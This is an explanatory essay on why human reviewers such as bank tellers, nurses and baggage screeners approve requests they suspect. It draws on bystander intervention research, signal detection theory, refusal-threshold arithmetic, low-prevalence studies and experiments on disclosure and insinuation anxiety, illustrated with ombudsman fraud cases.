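# Why human reviewers approve requests they find suspicious

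## The steps from noticing something odd to refusing a request

Many organisations require a person to approve a request before it takes effect. Bank tellers release wire transfers, pharmacists fill prescriptions, and help-desk workers reset passwords, and part of each job is to stop fraudulent or dangerous requests. These reviewers approve some bad requests because nothing looks wrong to them. They also approve some that they find suspicious, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

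*Senior falls victim to the grandparent scam*, a summary by OBSI, the Canadian ombudsman for banking complaints, describes such a case. A caller convinced an elderly customer, Ms. W, that her grandson was in jail in China after a drunk-driving accident and needed money for bail and a lawyer. She asked her branch to wire it to other people, saying that he could not get to a bank and a friend would bring him the cash. The employees doubted the story and told her that fraudsters often worked this way. They suggested that she at least put the grandson's name in the payment order, and they warned her again each time she came back. She declined the precautions, and they sent the wires. The caller was a fraudster, and Ms. W lost $123,000.

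Those employees held an oversight role, meaning that requests needed their approval before taking effect and they had a duty to stop bad ones. The person in this role is the reviewer, and whoever asks for approval is the requester. The role now also exists in software. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its user may have to answer permission prompts, which are messages that ask a person to allow or deny one action.

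Besides approving or refusing a request, a reviewer may be able to escalate it or hold it, which means pausing to check before deciding. In January 2025 a New Zealand bank held a customer's $500,000 payment for gold, partly because he had been scammed a week earlier. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme sided with the bank in *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026). A hold can still cost the customer money. This customer said the exchange rate moved during the delay and the gold cost him more, according to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*.

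Escalation means passing the request to someone with more authority or information. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Elderly scam victim's string of payments should have aroused bank's suspicions* (2024) describes another New Zealand case, in which an 84-year-old customer, Alice, told a teller that a run of growing overseas payments was "for family reasons". The teller found that this did not fit the pattern and rang the bank's fraud team. Alice's conversation with the investigator ended the scam. Refusing without escalating can achieve very little. One Chase branch in the United States refused an elderly customer's wire, and another branch sent a larger one, for $231,000, the same day. Apparently nothing in the bank's system had flagged the account for other employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chase let an elderly customer wire more than $600,000* (2022).

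Reviewers sometimes lack one or more of the four responses, or think they do. The *Ombudsman Decision* of February 2025 from CIFO, the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman, starts from a 2023 UK Supreme Court judgment that a bank must promptly make a payment its customer has authorised, however unwise. The ombudsman adds that stepping in may still be good practice where there are signs of fraud. A teller who has heard only about the duty to pay will not feel free to refuse.

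### The five-step model

Social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley's bystander intervention model describes how people get from seeing trouble to acting on it. Their work followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, after which a newspaper wrongly reported that 38 people had witnessed the attack and done nothing. In the experiment described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each student sat alone in a room, talked with others over an intercom, and heard one of them have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. All the other voices were recordings. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

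The students who stayed in their rooms knew about the seizure. When the experimenter came in after six minutes, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. It seemed to Darley and Latané that these students were still torn between the victim's distress and the fear of making fools of themselves, and had never decided against helping.

Gilhooly, Cairns and colleagues (2013), in *Framing the detection of elder financial abuse as professional bystander intervention*, carried the model over to bank and health workers who come across the financial abuse of old people. Such workers resemble bystanders, they argue, because detecting abuse is not their speciality. In this version a professional has to

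1. notice the relevant cues,
2. read them as probable abuse,
3. accept that acting on them is his or her own responsibility,
4. know what to do,
5. decide to do it.

A bad request gets through if the reviewer fails at any one of these five steps. Ms. W's wire transfer illustrates all five. One teller might key in the payment details without noticing that the payee is a stranger. A more attentive teller notices but finds a reason for it: the grandson is abroad, Ms. W has already sent him $35,000, and friends do run errands. A teller can nearly always find an innocent explanation. Gilhooly, Dalley and colleagues (2016) point out in *Financial Elder Abuse Through the Lens of the Bystander Intervention Model* that many people withdraw a lot of cash before a holiday, and that nobody concludes from Warren Buffett's modest lifestyle that he is being exploited.

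A teller who concludes that it is fraud may still think somebody else should deal with it. Head office has a fraud team, the colleague who served Ms. W last time presumably asked her about it, and the money is hers. The students who believed that others were listening were also less likely to act, although they denied that the others had influenced them. Extra listeners did not improve the victim's chance of getting help. If five listeners each respond with probability 0.31, independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵, or about 84%, practically the same as for one listener alone. Listeners in groups were also slower to respond. Darley and Latané calculated that the victim had about an even chance of getting help within 45 seconds from a lone listener and no chance from a group of five.

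Even if the teller accepts the responsibility, she may not know whether the branch can decline a properly authorised order, or which number to ring. The students had an easier task because they only had to walk down the corridor and tell an assistant. Darley and Latané distinguish this kind of reporting from direct intervention, such as pulling out a drowning swimmer, which often takes skill. In a bank, even reporting takes some knowledge of procedure. A teller who knows the procedure may still decide not to use it because the queue is long, Ms. W is in tears, or the grandson might really be in jail. Whether that last reason is a good one depends on the refusal threshold, which is how probable fraud must be before refusing is expected to do less harm than approving.

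The real employees clearly got past the first two steps, but how much further they got is unclear. They took on enough responsibility to warn Ms. W repeatedly, but it is unclear from OBSI's account whether they thought they had no power to refuse, or had it and chose not to use it. The model fits this case poorly because it treats intervention as all or nothing, while reviewers can also take partial steps, such as giving a warning. A warning may even make it easier to approve the request, since the reviewer has then done something.

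The bystander comparison also fits poorly because a reviewer has to approve a request before any harm can happen, whereas a bystander fails by doing nothing. We would expect an undecided bank teller to leave the money where it is, even though indecision in the 1968 experiment left the seizure victim without help. Presumably undecided tellers approve because a customer is waiting for an answer, and the experiment had no such person in it.

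### Three kinds of wrong approval

A wrong approval lets a bad request through, and a wrong refusal stops a legitimate one. Both terms describe outcomes and don't imply blame. For example, OBSI found that Ms. W's bank had acted appropriately. Wrong approvals happen in three ways.

The reviewer may not notice the anomaly. Patsy, an 86-year-old widow in New Zealand with no history of large cash withdrawals, took out $20,000 in May 2024 for a man posing as a police officer. The bank did not ask what the money was for, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Elderly customer's big cash withdrawal should have prompted questions* (2025).

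A reviewer may also notice something odd and explain it away. Dominique, who was 88, fell for much the same trick two months later, but her branch manager did ask what the cash was for. She gave the answer the caller had taught her, that it was a present for five visiting grandchildren. The manager suggested a transfer or a voucher, but she insisted on cash and the bank paid it out. In *Scam victim gave plausible explanation for large cash withdrawal* (2025), the Banking Ombudsman Scheme found nothing in her story that should have alerted a reasonable employee. In *DRN 5400450*, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service similarly found that staff who saw that a customer, Mrs B, was agitated could fairly have put it down to her having got lost in town and worrying that the branch was about to close.

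A reviewer overrides suspicion by approving a request they believe may well be bad. This happened with Ms. W's wires and in the Channel Islands case, where a Mrs P was paying into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Her bank blocked her accounts, referred transactions to its fraud department and told her that the investment might be a scam. Payments still went through, and she put her losses at more than £77,000. Neither the hold nor the escalation ended in a refusal. Escalating a request passes it to another person, who then has to get through the same five steps. Gilhooly and colleagues describe the same process when relatives and neighbours bring a case to a professional, and call it sequential bystander intervention.

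A list of warning signs, or a screen that shows the reviewer the odd feature, can help when the reviewer would otherwise miss it. Neither would have helped the employees who served Ms. W, because they knew the warning signs and recited them to her.

The line between explaining away a suspicion and overriding it is not sharp, however. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) describes how Brooke Levitt, a nurse in San Francisco, received an order to give a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills. That seemed a lot to her, and she thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and she gave him the pills. The order was an error. At some point her suspicion had turned into an explanation, and the awkwardness of interrupting the head nurse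 may have contributed.

Most US states require doctors to report the abuse of old people, and this duty seems to affect how doctors judge the evidence. Gilhooly and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which physicians gave the benefit of the doubt and wanted stronger evidence before they would report. If the prospect of having to act can weaken a suspicion in this way, a reviewer who later says she suspected nothing may be sincere, because she has talked herself out of a suspicion she did have.

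### Measuring which kind it was

The figure that an organisation can most easily get is its approval rate, the share of requests that its reviewers approve, and it is nearly useless for this purpose. Take 1,000 requests with a base rate of 1%, the base rate being the share of requests that are in fact bad. A reviewer who stops exactly those 10 approves 99% of the total. So does a reviewer who lets all 10 through and refuses 10 honest customers. Their catch rates, meaning the share of bad requests that they stop, are 100% and zero. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and a share *f* of legitimate requests wrongly refused, and leaving holds aside, the approval rate is

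1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

which is one number with three unknowns behind it. Even the catch rate lumps all the misses together. A catch rate of 40% is compatible with reviewers who noticed nothing in the other 60% of bad requests, and equally with reviewers who suspected every one of them.

A planted test, in which a tester inserts a bad request on purpose, gives the catch rate. To sort the misses, the tester must also find out what the reviewer was thinking. Darley and Latané tried to find out what their students were thinking by listening through the students' microphones and afterwards handing out a checklist of 15 thoughts. From what they heard and saw, they judged that almost every student had taken the seizure as real, yet 20 of 65 ticked the thought that it must be a fake. The students filled in the checklist after learning the truth, which may have changed what they remembered, so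 a tester would do better to ask before revealing anything.

Interviews can examine decisions made with real stakes, which laboratory studies lack. Gilhooly and colleagues collected 77 cases from 20 bank workers and 20 health workers using the critical incident technique, in which people recount a recent case in detail from the first suspicion to the end. They recruited only people who had suspected abuse at least once, and the sample cannot include cases in which nobody noticed anything. The interviews can therefore show what gets in the way after a suspicion forms, but not how often no suspicion forms.

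Researchers can also measure the gap between suspicion and action directly by writing cases with varied cues and asking readers separately how certain they are that something is wrong and how likely they would be to act. In ratings that Gilhooly and colleagues report, the average likelihood of acting was higher than the average certainty. They take this to mean that many professionals play safe when in doubt, which is the opposite of overriding a suspicion. But the two scales have no common unit, and people rating a case on paper are not facing a customer, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do at work.

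A record of a warning, a call to the fraud team or a block on an account is good evidence that somebody suspected something, but the lack of one proves little. The employee who served Patsy may have wondered about the $20,000 and kept quiet. In Alice's case, the New Zealand ombudsman reviewed the branch's records and concluded that two overseas payments through the same teller on one day should have aroused suspicion. The ombudsman didn't establish whether the teller was in fact suspicious, and didn't need to, because under the scheme's approach a bank may be liable either for missing a red flag or for detecting one and failing to respond properly. Complaint files also come mostly from customers who lost money, so nobody can work out from them how many bad requests staff stopped.

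## How strong a suspicion has to be before refusing pays

A reviewer may be right to approve a request they find suspicious. Where fraud is rare, most suspicions are wrong, and refusing an honest customer also does harm. The right choice depends on how likely the request is to be bad and how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Suspicion as uncertain evidence

Psychologists analyse such choices with signal detection theory, which applies whenever someone must tell two kinds of thing apart from uncertain evidence. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains it using the example of airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Each image gives the screener some amount of evidence that the bag holds a weapon. Dangerous bags tend to produce more evidence than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap.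 The screener therefore needs a cutoff, called the criterion, and raises the alarm when the evidence exceeds it.

How far apart the two ranges lie is the screener's sensitivity. If both are bell curves of equal width, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) follow from two percentages that a tester can count:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For a reviewer, H is the share of bad requests that arouse suspicion, and F is the share of legitimate requests that do. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who lowers her criterion suspects more bad requests and more legitimate ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, she needs better sensitivity, for example from learning a cue that better distinguishes bad requests from legitimate ones.

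A hypothetical reviewer handles 10,000 requests, of which 20 are fraudulent. She suspects 60% of the frauds and 2% of the legitimate requests (d′ ≈ 2.3, c ≈ 0.9). That is 12 frauds and about 200 legitimate requests, so 5.7% of her suspicions are right. She is a good judge, since a fraud is 30 times as likely as a legitimate request to make her suspicious, but most of her suspicions are wrong because there are 499 legitimate requests for every fraud.

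### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is bad, L the loss from a wrong approval and C the cost of a wrong refusal. Approving costs pL on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If a fraud costs $10,000 and a wrong refusal costs $200, the threshold is 200/10,200, or about 2%. The reviewer's suspicions are right 5.7% of the time, which is above the threshold, so she should refuse, even though she will be wrong about 94 times in 100. Refusing all 212 requests costs about $40,000 in wrong refusals and prevents $120,000 of fraud.

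With other numbers, she should approve. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1,000, perhaps because customers miss deadlines. The threshold rises to 9%, so a 5.7% chance of fraud no longer justifies refusing. Or suppose only 2 requests in 10,000 are fraudulent. Then about 0.6% of the requests that make her equally suspicious are fraudulent, which is below the original threshold of 2%. In both cases, a reviewer who approves despite her suspicion is doing what her organisation should want, even though some of those requests will turn out to be fraudulent and approving them will look inexcusable.

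The formula also assumes that a refusal stops the fraud, which was not true for the Chase customer who went to another branch. If some share of refused frauds succeed elsewhere, the average saving from refusing a fraud is lower than L by that share. In the invented example, refusing stops paying once about two thirds of refused frauds succeed elsewhere.

So far, C and L are the costs to everyone affected. The reviewer doesn't lose the $10,000, but she has to face the customer she refuses. Suppose a wrong approval feels only five times as bad to her as a wrong refusal, although it is fifty times as bad in dollars. Her private threshold is then 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, and she approves all 212 suspicious requests. A wrong approval would have to feel more than 16 times as bad before she refused. Employers, regulators and customers all influence how bad each mistake feels to her.

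All 20 frauds now get through. She noticed nothing wrong with eight of them and approved the other twelve despite her suspicion. As with Ms. W's tellers, a longer list of warning signs would do little to stop those twelve unless it made her much more certain.

This treats suspicion as either present or absent, but real suspicions vary in strength. Signal detection theory can allow for that by giving the reviewer two criteria, one for feeling suspicious and a higher one for refusing. With the same bell curves and a private threshold of 17%, she would refuse the most suspicious requests, about 4 of the frauds and 8 honest ones. She would approve another 8 frauds despite feeling suspicious, and the remaining 8 without suspecting anything.

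Telling her to be more suspicious could easily backfire. If she gets no better at telling frauds from legitimate requests, she can suspect 80% of the frauds only by also suspecting about 7% of the legitimate requests. That adds 4 frauds and more than 500 honest customers to her list. Refusing these extra requests would prevent $40,000 of fraud at a cost of over $100,000. Less than 1% of the added requests are fraudulent, well under the 2% threshold, even though the rate for the whole enlarged list is still slightly above it.

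### When the reviewer can hold the request

Suppose the reviewer can also hold a request at a cost of $50, including the cost of the delay to the customer, and that a check during the hold always reveals whether the request is bad. Holding is better than approving when $50 is less than p × $10,000, which means p is above 0.5%. It is better than refusing when $50 is less than (1 − p) × $200, which means p is below 75%. At a suspicion of 5.7%, holding therefore has the lowest expected cost of the three options.

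Holding all 212 suspicious requests costs $10,600, against $40,000 for refusing them and $120,000 for approving them. Holding is also cheap enough to use on weaker suspicions. It just about pays even in the version with only 2 frauds in 10,000 requests, where a suspicion was right 0.6% of the time and refusing did not pay. Holding all 10,000 requests would still be wasteful, because the checks would cost $500,000 and the 20 frauds together are worth $200,000.

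Few real checks are this reliable. If the check catches a share r of the bad requests and wrongly stops a share q of the good ones, a hold that costs h beats approving when

p > (h + qC) / (rL + qC)

With a check that catches half the frauds and wrongly stops a tenth of the honest customers, this comes to about 1.4%. Holding the 212 requests and then following the check's result costs about $74,600, because 6 frauds still get through. That is less than approving them all would cost, but much more than refusing them all would. Even if the check never stopped an honest customer, it would have to catch about 76% of the frauds to cost less than refusing every request.

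A request that passes a weak check can still be too risky to approve. About 186 requests pass this check, and 6 of them, or 3.2%, are frauds, which is above the 2% threshold for refusal. Based on the dollar figures, the reviewer should refuse whatever the result, so the $50 spent on the check is wasted. In practice, a pass probably gives her a reason to approve.

The figure for r must also describe the frauds that reach the check. Asking what the money is for might expose many scams, but it did not expose the one against Dominique, the 88-year-old New Zealander, because the caller had taught her an answer. The barcode scan that reassured Brooke Levitt, the nurse in San Francisco, could not have caught the mistake because it confirmed the dose in an order that was itself wrong. The person answering the question needs to know something that the fraudster has not supplied, so a call to the grandson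 on a number the family already had would have been a far better check for Ms. W than any further question to her.

### What happens when bad requests are rare

The invented reviewer's sensitivity stays the same however many frauds there are. Researchers have tested, mostly with pictures, whether this is true of real people. They call the base rate "prevalence" and measure the miss rate, the share of bad items that people let through.

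In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the experiment that started this line of work. Volunteers looked for tools in images that imitated the clutter of an X-rayed suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe's review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that false alarms became less common as misses rose.

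Professionals show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer in the clinic from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory. All six found the same seven of the missed cancers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

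| Task | Miss rate when bad items were rare | Miss rate when they were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools, 2005 | 30% (1% prevalence) | 7% (50%) |
| Radiologists, Evans and colleagues | 30% (about 1%) | 12% (50%) |
| Players of an airport-screening game | 73% (under 0.15%) | 8% (over 1%) |
| Trainees and novices comparing fingerprints | 70% (non-matching prints rare) | 45% (50%) |

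The figures for the game come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They are the most dramatic in the table and the hardest to interpret, because players looked for different objects at each frequency and the rare ones may have been harder to spot. In the fingerprint experiment, *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, a miss meant declaring that two prints from different people matched, and trainees did no better than novices.

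The radiologists' two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful there, yet they still found more cancers. The researchers could not have made the comparison fairer by raising prevalence in ordinary practice, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer.

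These extra misses could come from a higher criterion, lower sensitivity or both. To find out, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, raising their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices'. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

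Buser found such a shift in 71 professional baggage screeners. They caught fewer weapons and bombs, and raised fewer false alarms, when one bag in eight contained a threat than when every second bag did. Although they knew the proportion in advance, the effect took about 20 minutes of screening to develop fully. By the standard formula for d′, the screeners would have appeared more sensitive when threats were rarer. Buser considers this implausible and attributes it to the formula's assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, which does not hold for X-ray images.

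The criterion can also move the other way. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reprints the summary of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which false alarms rose when 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. When the experimenters raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 trials, the criterion changed with it but sensitivity did not.

Up to a point this shift is what the refusal threshold recommends. In terms of evidence, the formula amounts to refusing when what the reviewer sees is more likely to come from a bad request than from a good one by a factor of at least

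((1 − b) / b) × (C / L)

where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 50% and the invented costs, that factor is 0.02, so she should refuse unless the evidence strongly favours the customer. At 1% it is about 2. Somebody who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and so counts both kinds equally, would wait for a factor of 99. It is therefore sensible to respond to rarity, and the danger lies in responding to it while forgetting how much worse one of the errors is. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about cancer screening. Doubting reports of rare events is usually wise, they write, and it may not be when a rare event matters this much.

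The experiment closest to a reviewer's job is the second of three in *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021). In it, 704 people, including bar staff, police officers, border officers and security guards, decided whether a face in a video matched a passport photo. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents. All the groups accepted more fakes when fakes were rare, and professional experience made no reliable difference. Their criterion, the level of suspicion at which they rejected a document, shifted, but they were also worse at telling fakes from genuine documents whenever either kind was scarce. This loss of sensitivity matters for design because changing the penalty for each error can correct only the criterion.

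A criterion shift does not prove that anyone overrode a suspicion. A screener with a high criterion may suspect a knife and let it through, or may never consciously suspect it. Some targets certainly go unnoticed, because people cannot suspect an object they have not looked at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare. This is less likely to be a problem in face matching, where there are only two faces to compare. Weatherford and colleagues had people answer on a six-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", which could have shown how many of the accepted fakes had raised some doubt, but they reduced the answers to yes or no for the main analysis.

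Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some classification tasks, people have even widened their idea of what counts as a target as targets became scarcer. Reviewers at work get lopsided feedback, because an honest customer complains about a refusal immediately, while the victim of a scam may take weeks to find out. Experiments with full feedback or none are therefore an imperfect guide to how reviewers behave in a bank branch.

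### Presuming that people are honest

Requests usually come with an explanation, and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest, either because deception does not cross their minds or because they don't have enough evidence of it. A reviewer who suspects deception but lacks enough evidence may therefore still give the customer the benefit of the doubt.

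Because listeners believe most of what they hear, they judge true statements more accurately than lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who was then a master's student. It follows that a listener's overall accuracy depends on how many lies there are:

accuracy = (1 − b) × t + b × d

Here b is the share of statements that are lies, t the share of truths the listener believes and d the share of lies the listener detects. Suppose somebody believes 80% of truths and detects 30% of lies. With equal numbers of each, this person is right 55% of the time. With the same judgement, accuracy rises to almost 80% if only 1% of statements are lies and falls to 35% if 90% are. Deception experiments nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the consequences by reanalysing the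 field's main meta-analysis.

Levine came to believe that the presumption of honesty is "functional, adaptive, and conducive to correct inference". He had planned to call his idea Truth Bias Theory but replaced "bias" with "default" because "bias" sounded like a criticism. He is probably right about everyday conversation, where people who doubted every statement would wrong many honest speakers to catch a few liars.

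Accuracy is a poor measure for a reviewer, though, because it counts both errors equally. In the invented example, a reviewer who approves all 10,000 requests is right 99.8% of the time and loses $200,000. Warning people that they may hear lies doesn't solve the problem by itself. They detect more lies but also disbelieve more truths, which suggests that the warning shifts their criterion and has little effect on their sensitivity. Whether that helps depends on the base rate and on C and L.

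Critics of the theory doubt that people believe others by default. In their account, the Adaptive Lie Detector, people make an informed guess. When they have little else to go on, they believe a speaker because they know that most speakers are honest. In one of the critics' experiments, participants first learned how reliable four behavioural cues were, and were then told either that most people would lie or that most would tell the truth. When the cues were worthless, participants' judgements leaned towards what they had been told about the group. The more reliable the cues were, the less that information affected their judgements.

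If people make informed guesses, a teller who learns that a certain kind of request is often fraudulent should change her decisions. If they start from a default, the information may have no effect until something about the customer prompts her to use it. The experiment supports the first view, at least for people who have just received the information and have no better cue. Buser's screeners are a reason for caution, because knowing the proportion of dangerous bags did not fully affect their decisions until they had screened some bags.

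Presuming honesty works badly where lies are concentrated. Very few of a bank's customers are being defrauded on any given day, but scams make up a much larger share of urgent wires to strangers for a grandson's bail. Ms. W's tellers needed to start from the share of scams among requests like hers. If one such request in three were a scam, the probability that hers was one would be 33% before they had noticed anything else about her, well above even the private threshold of 17%. They could not then count the bail story as a further warning sign, because the 33% already includes it. Judging her honesty would not have helped either, because she believed what she was telling them.

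## Why refusing feels like an accusation

Ms. W's tellers believed she was telling them the truth, but refusing her wire would still have implied that they thought a stranger had fooled her. When a caller might be an impostor, or a colleague wants an unusual exception, a refusal can imply something worse, that the person may be dishonest. Most of these people are honest and may well resent this. A reviewer can avoid insulting an honest person by approving the request.

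This discomfort differs from the cost of a wrong refusal because the reviewer feels it even when her suspicion is right. A fraudster can act just as offended as an honest customer. Suppose refusing anybody costs the reviewer s in discomfort, and let C and L now stand for how bad a wrong refusal and a wrong approval feel to her. Refusing costs her s + (1 − p)C on average and approving costs pL, so she refuses only when

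p > (C + s) / (C + L)

In the earlier example, a wrong approval felt five times as bad to the reviewer as a wrong refusal, which gave her a private threshold of 17%. If the discomfort of refusing feels as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold doubles to 33%. If it feels as bad as a wrong approval, the threshold reaches 100%, and she will approve even a request she knows to be bad, so more evidence would not change her decision.

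### Taking advice they knew was bad

People sometimes behave like this. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which one stranger advised another. In the first, which involved 120 pairs in Pittsburgh, a chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B, in which the roll of a die decided the prize. A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most of the advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took B. Some of them had to disclose this in a written statement, which ended by saying it was in their interest for the chooser to pick B. The chooser read the list of prizes and the recommendation, then marked a choice while the adviser watched.

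When the adviser had nothing to gain from B, and so nearly always recommended A, 7% of choosers took B. That rose to 42% when the adviser had a hidden interest in B, and to 76% when the adviser admitted the interest. Advisers who admitted it recommended B slightly more often, but that doesn't explain the rise from 42% to 76%, because among choosers whose adviser recommended B, 53% took it without the admission and 81% with it.

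The adviser's admission of a personal interest also made these choosers trust the advice less. They were less inclined to agree that the adviser had put their interests first, and less pleased with their choice. But they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable saying no. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the way people give to beggars they would rather have avoided. Once both people know what the adviser stands to gain, the advice works like a request for a favour.

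Raising the stakes did not weaken the effect. With a top prize of $50 and a bigger gap between the lotteries, 75% took the worse one after an admission and 30% without one. In another version, only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was, which gave the chooser some reason to rely on the advice, and 82% took the worse lottery after an admission and 55% without one. These sums are small compared with a customer's savings, and the choosers were giving up their own prizes, whereas a teller is usually releasing somebody else's money.

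Three of the experiments tested ways of reducing the pressure. The table gives the share of choosers who took the worse lottery.

| Change | Adviser admits the interest and watches the choice | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters reveal the interest in a private note | 75% | 53% |
| Same, and the chooser knows that the adviser is aware of the note | 77% | 60% |
| Same, and the chooser knows that the adviser is unaware of it | 77% | 43% |
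| Chooser decides after the adviser has left | 71% | 42% |
| Chooser decides in front of the adviser, then can revise after the adviser has left | 71% | 41% |

In the experiments with notes, choosers had similarly low trust in the advice no matter who revealed the adviser's interest. But who revealed it affected what the adviser could infer from a refusal. When the adviser didn't know about the note, choosers could take A without appearing to reject a plea for help, and under half took B. Generosity doesn't explain this well, because taking B would have helped the adviser just as much whether or not the adviser knew about the note.

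Deciding in private did not remove the pressure completely. In private, 42% took B when the adviser had admitted the interest, compared with 12% when the adviser had kept quiet about it. The adviser would still find out what they chose a few days later, when a gift voucher did or didn't arrive.

Among choosers whose adviser admitted an interest and recommended B, 88% took B while the adviser watched, even though they knew they could change their minds later. After the adviser left, 43% of them switched. The chance to revise let them undo what they had agreed to, but it apparently didn't help them refuse in person. A reviewer would benefit in the same way only if the request hadn't yet taken effect or somebody could reverse it. A hold that lets her decide after the customer has gone home comes closer to the private choice.

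These experiments are unusually good evidence of people acting against their own judgement. The choosers reported their distrust only after choosing, which may have affected their answers, but in five of the six experiments they could see from the full list of prizes that B was worse. Their certainty also limits how well the findings apply to reviewers. A reviewer rarely knows that a request is bad, so she can give in to the pressure and tell herself that the customer is probably honest.

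### The fear of implying distrust

The choosers mainly felt pressure to be helpful, whereas a reviewer may be more afraid of giving offence. In four later experiments the same researchers measured this fear, which they call insinuation anxiety, the worry that the adviser will take a refusal to mean you think he is biased or corrupt. A patient who declines to join a drug trial could have many reasons, such as being happy with her present drug. But if the doctor has just mentioned that he gets a fee for each patient he refers, distrust becomes an obvious explanation, and she may agree to the trial to avoid seeming to distrust him.

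Three of the experiments asked people to imagine being a patient while they listened to a recorded doctor. In the first, which had 112 participants, mentioning a referral fee made people more worried that they would seem to think the doctor was biased. Their average worry rose from 2.4 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, while trust fell from 4.0 to 3.7. Participants were about as likely as before to say they would follow the advice, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

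The second experiment, with 785 participants, compared ways of disclosing the doctor's interest. Average anxiety was 2.3 when nobody mentioned the interest and about 2.7 or 2.8 when the doctor did, whether or not the law required him to. It was 2.5 when the receptionist handed over a sheet with the same information. In the third experiment, 485 university alumni felt about as anxious when the doctor's interest was large as when it was small. They felt less anxious, and trusted him more, when he said he had nothing to gain, though a dishonest person can say that too.

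In the second and third experiments, disclosure made people less likely to say they would follow the advice. The researchers suspected that imagining a doctor doesn't produce much discomfort, so they ran the fourth experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man they had trained asked passengers to fill in a short survey, then offered them either $5 in cash or a draw worth $4.72 on average.

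When he gave no advice, 8% took the draw. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he mentioned before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they took it. When he told another group that the draw carried some risk, 17% took it, so the extra conversation didn't cause the increase.

It is less clear that insinuation anxiety caused the increase. Anxiety was only slightly higher among passengers who heard about the bonus, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07). The effect on choices came from the women. After hearing about the bonus, 47% of them took the draw, compared with 15% of those who heard only the recommendation. For men the figures were 29% and 32%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, which may have had something to do with the one man who played the adviser throughout. Women who heard about the bonus also felt more pressure to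 help him. The ferry experiment therefore shows that admitting an interest can more than double compliance, but not whether people comply because they fear insulting the adviser or because they want to help him.

If the fear of seeming to accuse someone does affect reviewers, it should affect them most when a refusal obviously depends on their own opinion of the requester. A bank that calls back to confirm every large wire transfer would not single anybody out. This prediction follows from the researchers' reasoning, but none of their experiments tested it.

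### Handing over an unlocked phone

The advisers stood to gain if the other person agreed. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested a request with no such gain for the person asking, to find out whether courts misjudge how free people feel to refuse a police search. A student experimenter in ordinary clothes asked 103 people who had come to a university laboratory for a study to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". All but three complied.

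A second group only imagined the request. In that group, 28% said they would hand over their phones, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. They expected to feel freer to refuse (4.1 on a seven-point scale) than the first group felt (3.3).

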